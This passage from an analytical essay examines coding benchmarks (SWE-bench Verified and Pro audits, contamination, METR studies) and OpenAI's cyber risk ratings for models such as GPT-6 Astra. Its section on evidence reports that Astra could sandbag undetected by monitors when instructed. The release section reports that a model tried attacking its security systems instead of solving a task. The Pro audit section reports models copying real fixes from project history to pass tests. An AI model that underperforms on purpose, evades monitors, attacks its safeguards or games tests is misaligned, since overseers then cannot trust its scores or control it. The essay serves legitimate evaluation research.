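By August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of the tasks. The score now also mattered to OpenAI for assessing risk, because its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous abilities, treated autonomous software engineering as a key part of a "medium" risk level. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark underestimated the models because some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. For risk assessment, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the model could reach the risk level without anyone noticing.

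In one such task, a user of the library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The maintainers decided to keep ignoring the setting and to warn users that they would remove it later. The hidden test checks the exact wording of this warning. The maintainers chose that wording in a discussion the model never sees, so even an excellent programmer with the same information would almost certainly fail.

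OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for how badly the issue was underspecified, and again for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 removed the task. This strict rule would remove 39% of good tasks if each developer wrongly objected to 15% of them. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

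With the best harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2%, up from 16%. Some of the increase probably came from easier tasks, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty. Some of the removed tasks could be solved. If the 500 are typical of the tasks that survived, the two scores imply that GPT-4o had solved about 8% of the removed ones.

OpenAI also found that scores depended heavily on the harness. On an easier subset, the older GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. OpenAI therefore advised repeating risk assessments whenever harnesses improve, since outsiders may get better results from a model than its developer did. In August 2024 the benchmark served two of the four uses. It left researchers plenty of room for improvement and gave safety staff one piece of evidence about a risk level. But removing unfair tasks also made every model look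 better, which helped anyone who wanted to advertise one.

### The score in launch announcements

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it used the model's SWE-bench Verified score to sell it. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) begins by calling the model state of the art on key coding benchmarks and gives the score as 74.9%. The general launch post gave the same figure as a result for "real-world coding". The benchmark's 500 issues are real, but they all come from 12 Python projects. The screeners had estimated that 196 of them would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

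OpenAI had also run only 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own computers. GPT-5's score on all 500 could have been anywhere from about 71.5% to 76.1%. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. OpenAI's lead of 0.4 points was much smaller than the uncertainty from the missing tasks, even before allowing for luck.

Companies also differed in how many attempts they allowed. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% for single attempts and 82.0% when the model made several attempts and another model chose the best. Both figures are legitimate, but only the lower one applies to a customer who pays for one attempt.

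Published scores also differ in the harness used. The news site Noqta reports that Anthropic's own score for Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, was 87.6%, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI lists 83% and 79% for the same two models. It uses 484 tasks and its own harness, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

| Model | Score on Verified | Who ran it and how |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | OpenAI, 477 tasks |
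| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Anthropic, 500 tasks, single attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | Anthropic, best of several attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | Epoch AI, 484 tasks |

The new model scored almost 7 points higher than its predecessor by Anthropic's figures, and about 4 points higher by Epoch AI's. Both sets of figures show a gain, but comparing Anthropic's figure for one model with Epoch AI's for the other would give a gain of either 2 points or 9, depending on which source is used for which model.

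The main ranking on the SWE-bench website mixes simple programs with elaborate systems that make many attempts, so the site also has a separate table for comparing the models themselves. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that its own harness for this kind of comparison had reached 65% on Verified with 100 lines of code. So by then a strong model no longer needed an elaborate harness to get a respectable score.

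Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. He imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. In 2025 such a director could reasonably have used the score to help exclude a model that solved 30% of the tasks, but not to decide which of two models near 75% was better. Advertisers mostly used it to compare models that close.

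### The audit of February 2026

Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown.

The auditors chose 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. For example, the tests for a bug in the tool pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behavior that the issue didn't describe. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues,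 but the model is given only one of them and must pass the tests for all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That overstates the finding, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which a good model often failed. It found flaws in 82 of them, or about 16% of the full benchmark. The audit doesn't show how many of the 362 unaudited tasks are flawed.

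The screening, in which three developers checked each task, removed about 1,160 tasks and left about 540. If 16% of the remaining tasks were flawed, the developers had missed nearly 90. Assuming that everything they removed was flawed, they had still caught about 93% of the flawed tasks. The rate after screening was as high as 16% because the original benchmark contained so many flawed tasks.

If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that, which would explain the slowdown. That limit would also make Claude Opus 4.7's 87.6% two months later suspicious, because the model would have had to pass at least 20 of the flawed tasks, which reject most correct solutions. The model might have seen the answers, or it might have guessed some of the hidden requirements, since OpenAI describes the tasks as extremely difficult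 or impossible and some may therefore be solvable.

### How contamination shows in one task

OpenAI first noticed contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A user wanted forms that let people edit existing records without adding new ones. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the user's request doesn't mention that name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced an `edit_only` parameter in about version 4.1, then added the parameter and passed the tests.

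A programmer working only from the issue might have solved the user's problem better and still failed the tests. A pass on this task is therefore evidence that the model had seen the answer, but only weak evidence of its skill. The benchmark's two faults made each other worse, because a model that remembers the tests' unstated requirements is more likely to pass. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on Verified, as much as the best score had risen in six months.

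OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for the same problem: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answer to each task and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the answer. All three had memorised some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from little more than the task's identification number.

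This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish how many each model remembered or how much this raised its score. Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks is a better way to estimate the effect. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two older coding benchmarks and found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the examples most and least similar to the training data. Common examples may also be easier, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

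OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. By then the benchmark was no longer useful for deciding what research to pursue, at least for the strongest models, because there was hardly any real progress left to measure. It also didn't help with OpenAI's original risk question, because models could evidently do short software repairs on their own, and a few points more or less didn't change that. It could still help a buyer rule out a weak model. It remained as useful as ever in advertising, and Anthropic continued to report it in April.

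### SWE-bench Pro and its withdrawal

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had published in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, took 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including start-ups' private codebases. Some of the problems could take a professional days to solve. GPT-5 had the highest score, 23.3%. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the open-source part uses code whose licences discourage companies from training on it, and experts rewrote the issues to add missing requirements.

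In April 2026 news coverage switched to the new benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* led with Opus 4.7's score of 64.3%, compared with 53.4% for its predecessor and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Ganhotra found that OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned evidence of memorisation in their launch announcements that month, but in footnotes to scores they still advertised.

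The launches also included scores that outsiders could not check. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal test called Expert-SWE, without describing what was in it. On its launch page for Opus 4.7, Anthropic quoted a customer who found that the model resolved three times as many tasks as its predecessor on "Rakuten-SWE-Bench". A company's test on its own work may be excellent evidence for that company, but the familiar name can lead others to mistake it for a public standard.

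OpenAI then also audited Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731), and five engineers who reviewed each flagged task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

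Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading task descriptions. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Other tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks.

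These figures also make the top score of 80.3% look odd. Excluding tasks whose main fault was leniency, the engineers considered about 180 tasks unfair to a model that does good work. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 75%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least 36 of the unfair tasks, unless the engineers were too severe. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had found that some models searched the project's history for the real fix and copied it, which is one way to pass an unfair task.

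Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro in its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit appeared. The Decoder reports that the change raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring of the two would have bought a different product after the switch, although neither product had changed.

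OpenAI, which discredited both benchmarks, sells models that compete on them. When it gave up on Verified, Anthropic held the record, and The Decoder pointed out that it might suit OpenAI to retire a test on which contamination can inflate rivals' scores. Anthropic's models were also ahead on Pro in April. But the audits are convincing whatever OpenAI's motives, because anyone can look up the tests for `get_annotation` and OpenAI named its own model as contaminated. Epoch AI also labels Verified "flawed", and Artificial Analysis dropped Pro on its own initiative.

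Ganhotra raises the more serious objection that OpenAI published its findings but not which tasks it considered broken, so nobody else can recalculate the scores without them. He wants every ranking to come with an audit trail that shows how people checked the tasks, which ones they removed, and how each model scores on the cleaner subset. Pro might have kept some value for research if OpenAI had listed the broken tasks, but without that list, by July 2026 it was useful for little more than helping buyers make a rough first selection and advertising to customers who had not heard about the audit.

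### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict but unlikely to find any that were too lenient. Lenient tests are the greater worry for a buyer. In March, METR (2026) looked at patches that had passed.

METR had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 model-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had once accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 to allow for this inconsistency.

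Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks, and maintainers would merge its patches on 25%. Its adjusted merge rate is 25/0.68, or about 37%. In the actual results, adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed.

The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from roughly 53% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 31% and 47%. Even the top of that range is well below 60%, so the main finding holds. The evidence that merge rates also improve more slowly than test scores is much weaker, and METR found that this result depended on which models were included.

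The reasons for rejection matter to a buyer. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a programmer can tidy up. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 was considerably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, a difference the test score doesn't show.

METR does not conclude that the models couldn't do better. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may write cleaner code. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected patch in only 1 of 27 tasks. This could still be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because a flawed test affects a model's score only when it rejects a correct solution the model has written. With only 27 tasks, the true share of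 tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could also be as high as 19%.

### Whether developers work faster

A firm that buys a coding model usually wants its programmers to get more done. That depends on the time spent writing instructions, waiting and checking the result, as well as on whether the patches pass the tests. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure the effect.

METR ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had. At the time, the best models could solve between 40% and 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help.

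A second trial began in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 and gave reasons not to trust them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

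Both later estimates suggest that AI now saves time, although neither rules out a slowdown. The main difficulty is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI 2 hours but take him 20 hours.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours with or without AI, and two take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it finds no saving. METR therefore thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates. It had also cut the developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made them less willing to accept the restriction. It planned to redesign the trial.

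Other estimates rely on company records. Anthropic stated that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that the code is no more verbose than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much. METR's maintainers had rejected some working patches because they were verbose or badly written, so anyone relying on the result would first have to check the quality of Anthropic's code.

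## OpenAI's cyber levels: a measured ability that decides release

OpenAI's safety staff had used SWE-bench as one piece of evidence about a risk level. In September 2026 the company rated a model at the top of its scale for hacking ability, and the rating affected how it trained the model and who could use it for what. OpenAI set its levels before the tests, as ARPA did for speech recognition in 1971. But reaching an OpenAI level brings restrictions instead of credit, so the developer may have reason to hope that its model falls short.

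### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

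OpenAI's cybersecurity levels refer to zero-day exploits and hardened systems. An exploit uses a flaw in software to gain access or control. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't know about yet, so they haven't been able to fix it. A hardened system has extra defences against such attacks.

| Level | What the model can do (either is enough) | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
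| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks | Protect the model from theft, and have safeguards against misuse before release and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

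These definitions contain no scores, and terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "many" are open to argument. In December 2025, OpenAI said High meant models that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first half sounds closer to Critical, and the second requires only assistance, not automation. OpenAI had therefore described the same level in two noticeably different ways within eight months.

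### What evidence counts and who decides

OpenAI starts with automated benchmarks and sets an indicative threshold for each in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level. If the results are unclear, experts can try to get the model to do harmful things, or outside organisations can test it.

The testers try to measure the most an attacker could get from the model. They use its strongest settings, the best available harness and, if necessary, a special version that rarely refuses. Harnesses keep improving, so OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound. It also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks and refuses 8 scores 68. The wholesaler who tested models on invoices instead counted every invoice a model referred back as a failure. Both rules are sensible because overestimating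 the model is the worse mistake for the wholesaler, while the safety staff have more to fear from underestimating it.

A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, though it doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted.

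The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. It considers all the evidence, not just whether a score exceeds a number. It then recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the company's board can review that decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

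### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High rating

In a capture-the-flag exercise, contestants break into a vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began to plan as though every new model might reach the High level. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* still put GPT-5.2-Codex below that level.

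The company changed its answer for GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released on 5 February 2026. It had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test for each skill.

The tests use different scoring rules because they measure different skills. On the professional capture-the-flag tasks, a model gets credit for a task if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on every task would score about 93%. This rule is reasonable if an attacker can keep trying. On the consistency test, which uses flaws in web applications, the score is the average success rate of single attempts, so a model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 20%.

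GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds; its predecessor had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the consistency test and its predecessor 87%. Each model tried 34 tasks three times, so the difference was about three attempts out of 102. If this test decided whether a model met the consistency threshold, luck could easily have made both models pass or both fail.

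OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. The tests had no defenders who might notice the attack and stop it, and the simulated networks were tidier than real ones. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, calls the rating a conservative posture in its *Model Evaluation*. In Irregular's tests, the model performed strongly on single tasks but did not complete any of the long attack scenarios.

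Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) quoted both his post and the company's more careful statement. Anyone who read only the post would have thought OpenAI had shown that the model reached the "high" level, when the company had only been unable to rule it out.

### What the two errors cost

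The developer can make two errors. It can restrict a safe model, which deprives customers of something useful, or release a dangerous one. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, R the cost of restricting a safe model and D the expected cost of releasing a dangerous one without restrictions. If restrictions remove the danger, restricting is cheaper when

q · D > (1 − q) · R

which is the same as q > R / (R + D).

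For a hypothetical developer, R is $500 million, mostly from lost sales and from flaws that defenders find too late. Releasing a dangerous model would create a 5% chance of an attack that causes $200 billion of damage, so D is $10 billion. The developer should restrict any model that has more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 95 of those pass its tests. Of the 900 safe models, 270 also pass because they have the tested skills, but they lack something else that a real attack requires.

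| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | 95 | 270 | 26% |
| Fails at least one | 5 | 630 | 0.8% |

A model that passes is probably safe, but the developer should still restrict it. The expected cost of restricting it is $370 million (74% of $500 million), while the expected cost of releasing it is $2.6 billion (26% of $10 billion). So "cannot rule out" can be a good enough reason to restrict a model even when it is a poor reason to believe the model is dangerous. If the developer restricted only models it was 95% sure were dangerous, it would release all 365 that passed, including the 95 dangerous ones.

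The calculation counts everybody's costs, but the developer would pay only part of the damage. If it expected to bear $200 million of the $10 billion and all of the $500 million, its break-even point would be 71% rather than 5%, and it would release every model in the table. This is the main argument for letting somebody else set the level, or at least check the decision.

Cheaper restrictions lower the break-even point for everyone. If restricting a model cost $100 million, a 1% chance that it was dangerous would be enough to justify doing so. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that after the February rating, the company let people keep using GPT-5.3-Codex but sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. Even so, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many people who defend computer systems were getting high refusal rates from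 the leading models.

### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests for such abilities. In April 2026 it tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Three successes show that the model can do the task, as long as nobody helped and it didn't cheat. How often it would succeed is much less certain, since the exact binomial 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. That would be a serious problem for a buyer who needs reliable work, but an attacker may need only one success and can often try again. Even with a true rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about half the time.

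The result also can't establish that Mythos Preview is better than a rival that failed all ten of its attempts. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time by chance. The rival's failures wouldn't show that it was harmless either, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, by the method the wholesaler used for invoices.

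When a task has many steps, a small improvement in a model's success rate at each step can greatly increase how often it completes the whole task. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it would finish only 3%, and ten attempts would most likely all fail. At 98%, it would finish 52%. Safety teams should therefore record how far failed attempts get, because a team that waits for the first complete success may get little warning before such successes become common.

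The simulation doesn't show how the model would do against a real company's network, where staff may notice an intruder. The result alone also doesn't establish which of OpenAI's levels the model meets. It is evidence for High if the simulated network was reasonably hardened. Critical would require attacks on properly hardened targets, with either a new kind of attack or many zero-day exploits.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

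OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High but not Critical. The strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, could find flaws and produce parts of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out a complete attack on hardened targets by itself.

Its successor did much better. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. The company stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

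On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed the model had reached Critical. This was a claim about what Astra could do, whereas the August statement had been about what the company didn't know.

The automated tests contributed less to this than you would expect from their scores. OpenAI had stopped using two of the three tests behind the February rating because new models had saturated them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which models build exploits from known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found two previously unknown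 flaws.

The strongest evidence came from experts who watched Astra attack real, widely used software in a laboratory and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke through a web browser's defences in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

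Irregular, the outside tester, got results that were less clear-cut.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products, 226 challenges | 34 | 86 |
| The seven "Elite" challenges | 0 | 0 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |

Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at the long scenarios. Seven months earlier, GPT-5.3-Codex had completed no tests of this type. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against many hardened systems, and the company described only two such attacks in detail.

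These findings can be reconciled. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Seven failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. Still, a strict reader could accept that Astra had broken into hardened systems but doubt that it could break into "many". The designation seems right as a decision about safeguards, because missing a dangerous ability would do more harm than adding unneeded safeguards, but the published evidence that it is factually correct is less complete.

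### From the rating to the release

OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, two days after the rating. The model's level required the company to halt development, but OpenAI could still sell it because its rule made release depend on a second judgement, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company concluded that they did.

To make this judgement, OpenAI measured the safeguards separately from the ability. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and Sol refused 59%. Other software also checks the conversation, so a jailbreak that gets past the model may still fail. In another test, the model had a hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Sol tried this in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But OpenAI later added that an absence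 of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The 2025 rules set no score that the safeguards have to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on them, calls even the High standard very vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. The criticism seems fair, because two honest people could look at 91.5% and disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the framework has no rule for settling the disagreement.

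OpenAI also withheld some of the abilities it had tested from the published version. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, that version would not build demonstration exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. OpenAI divides this programme into Blue, which covers work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, and Red, which gives access to models trained specially for security research. Restricting some uses hinders users less than restricting the whole model, but OpenAI admitted that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

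The rule for Critical requires OpenAI to halt development, which it did only in part. In July, agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller ones continued. The large run resumed on 28 August, four days before the Critical rating. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it did. On that reading, the duty to halt applies only from when the developer announces that a model is Critical until it announces that it has specified the safeguards, and the developer chooses both dates.

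OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 framework that it expected to update it again before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was working on an update. OpenAI seems not to have published one before it rated Astra, and the announcement of the rating uses the 2025 definitions.

On 5 November OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers of Daybreak Red, and planned to offer it to the rest within weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI had again paused training of its strongest models in late September after further incidents, and resumed in October with more protection and the models cut off from the internet.

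### A warning that also advertises

A bank that wants a model to find security flaws in its systems may well read "Critical" as a recommendation. The NDTV report on GPT-6 Cyber gives both the rating and the number of flaws the model had found in a well-known browser. A customer could take both as reasons to buy, though neither is misleading.

OpenAI also used ExploitBench in both ways. Futurum Group lists the score of 100% among Astra's launch results, alongside its scores for mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI warns in its system card that the ExploitBench score may be inflated. This hardly matters for the safety decision, because an inflated score leads to more caution and the experts had better evidence. It matters a lot to a customer comparing models, since a rival that had seen fewer of the flaws in training could score lower and still be just as good at finding new ones.

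Publicity gives a developer a reason to exaggerate the danger, but the cost of safeguards gives it a reason to play the danger down. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitored, and it also had to delay parts of Astra's development. Outsiders can't easily tell which incentive is stronger, and they have no reason to expect the two to cancel out. The August warning probably wasn't just advertising, since it led the company to stop some of its own research. However, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had publicised Astra's solutions to ten mathematical problems only days earlier.

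A developer that controls the scale can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI abolished the "medium" level for which it had cleaned up SWE-bench, explaining that the lower levels had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped tracking persuasion. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies would deal with it. The updated framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

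Outside testers limit this freedom somewhat, because they can embarrass a developer that ignores them, but they can't stop a release. OpenAI published the failures Irregular reported against hardened targets, although they weakened the case for its own rating, and it promised to have government agencies test Astra. But the framework calls for independent tests only when OpenAI considers them warranted and they are "available and feasible".

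### The level in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a capability level by law. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if those models have systemic risk. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act requires suitable technical methods for evaluating this, "including indicators and benchmarks", but specifies no particular benchmark or score.

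It does contain one number. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and stays just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10^25 and cross it.

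Training computation is a poor measure of hacking ability, because efficient methods can keep a dangerous model below the threshold and wasteful ones can push a harmless model above it. But it is easy to estimate before training begins, and neither contamination nor sandbagging can distort it. To correct such errors, the Act lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's benchmark results, autonomy, available tools and number of users.

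Unlike OpenAI's levels, the EU's level changes as the field advances, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. This suits a law meant to cover the most advanced models at any given time, but it doesn't show whether a particular model can hack into a power station. The developer has to find that out, because its legal duties include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for such duties, lists large-scale cyberattacks among the systemic risks.

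The developer therefore still does most of the testing, but it no longer has the final say. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold, evaluate the model itself, fine the developer and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

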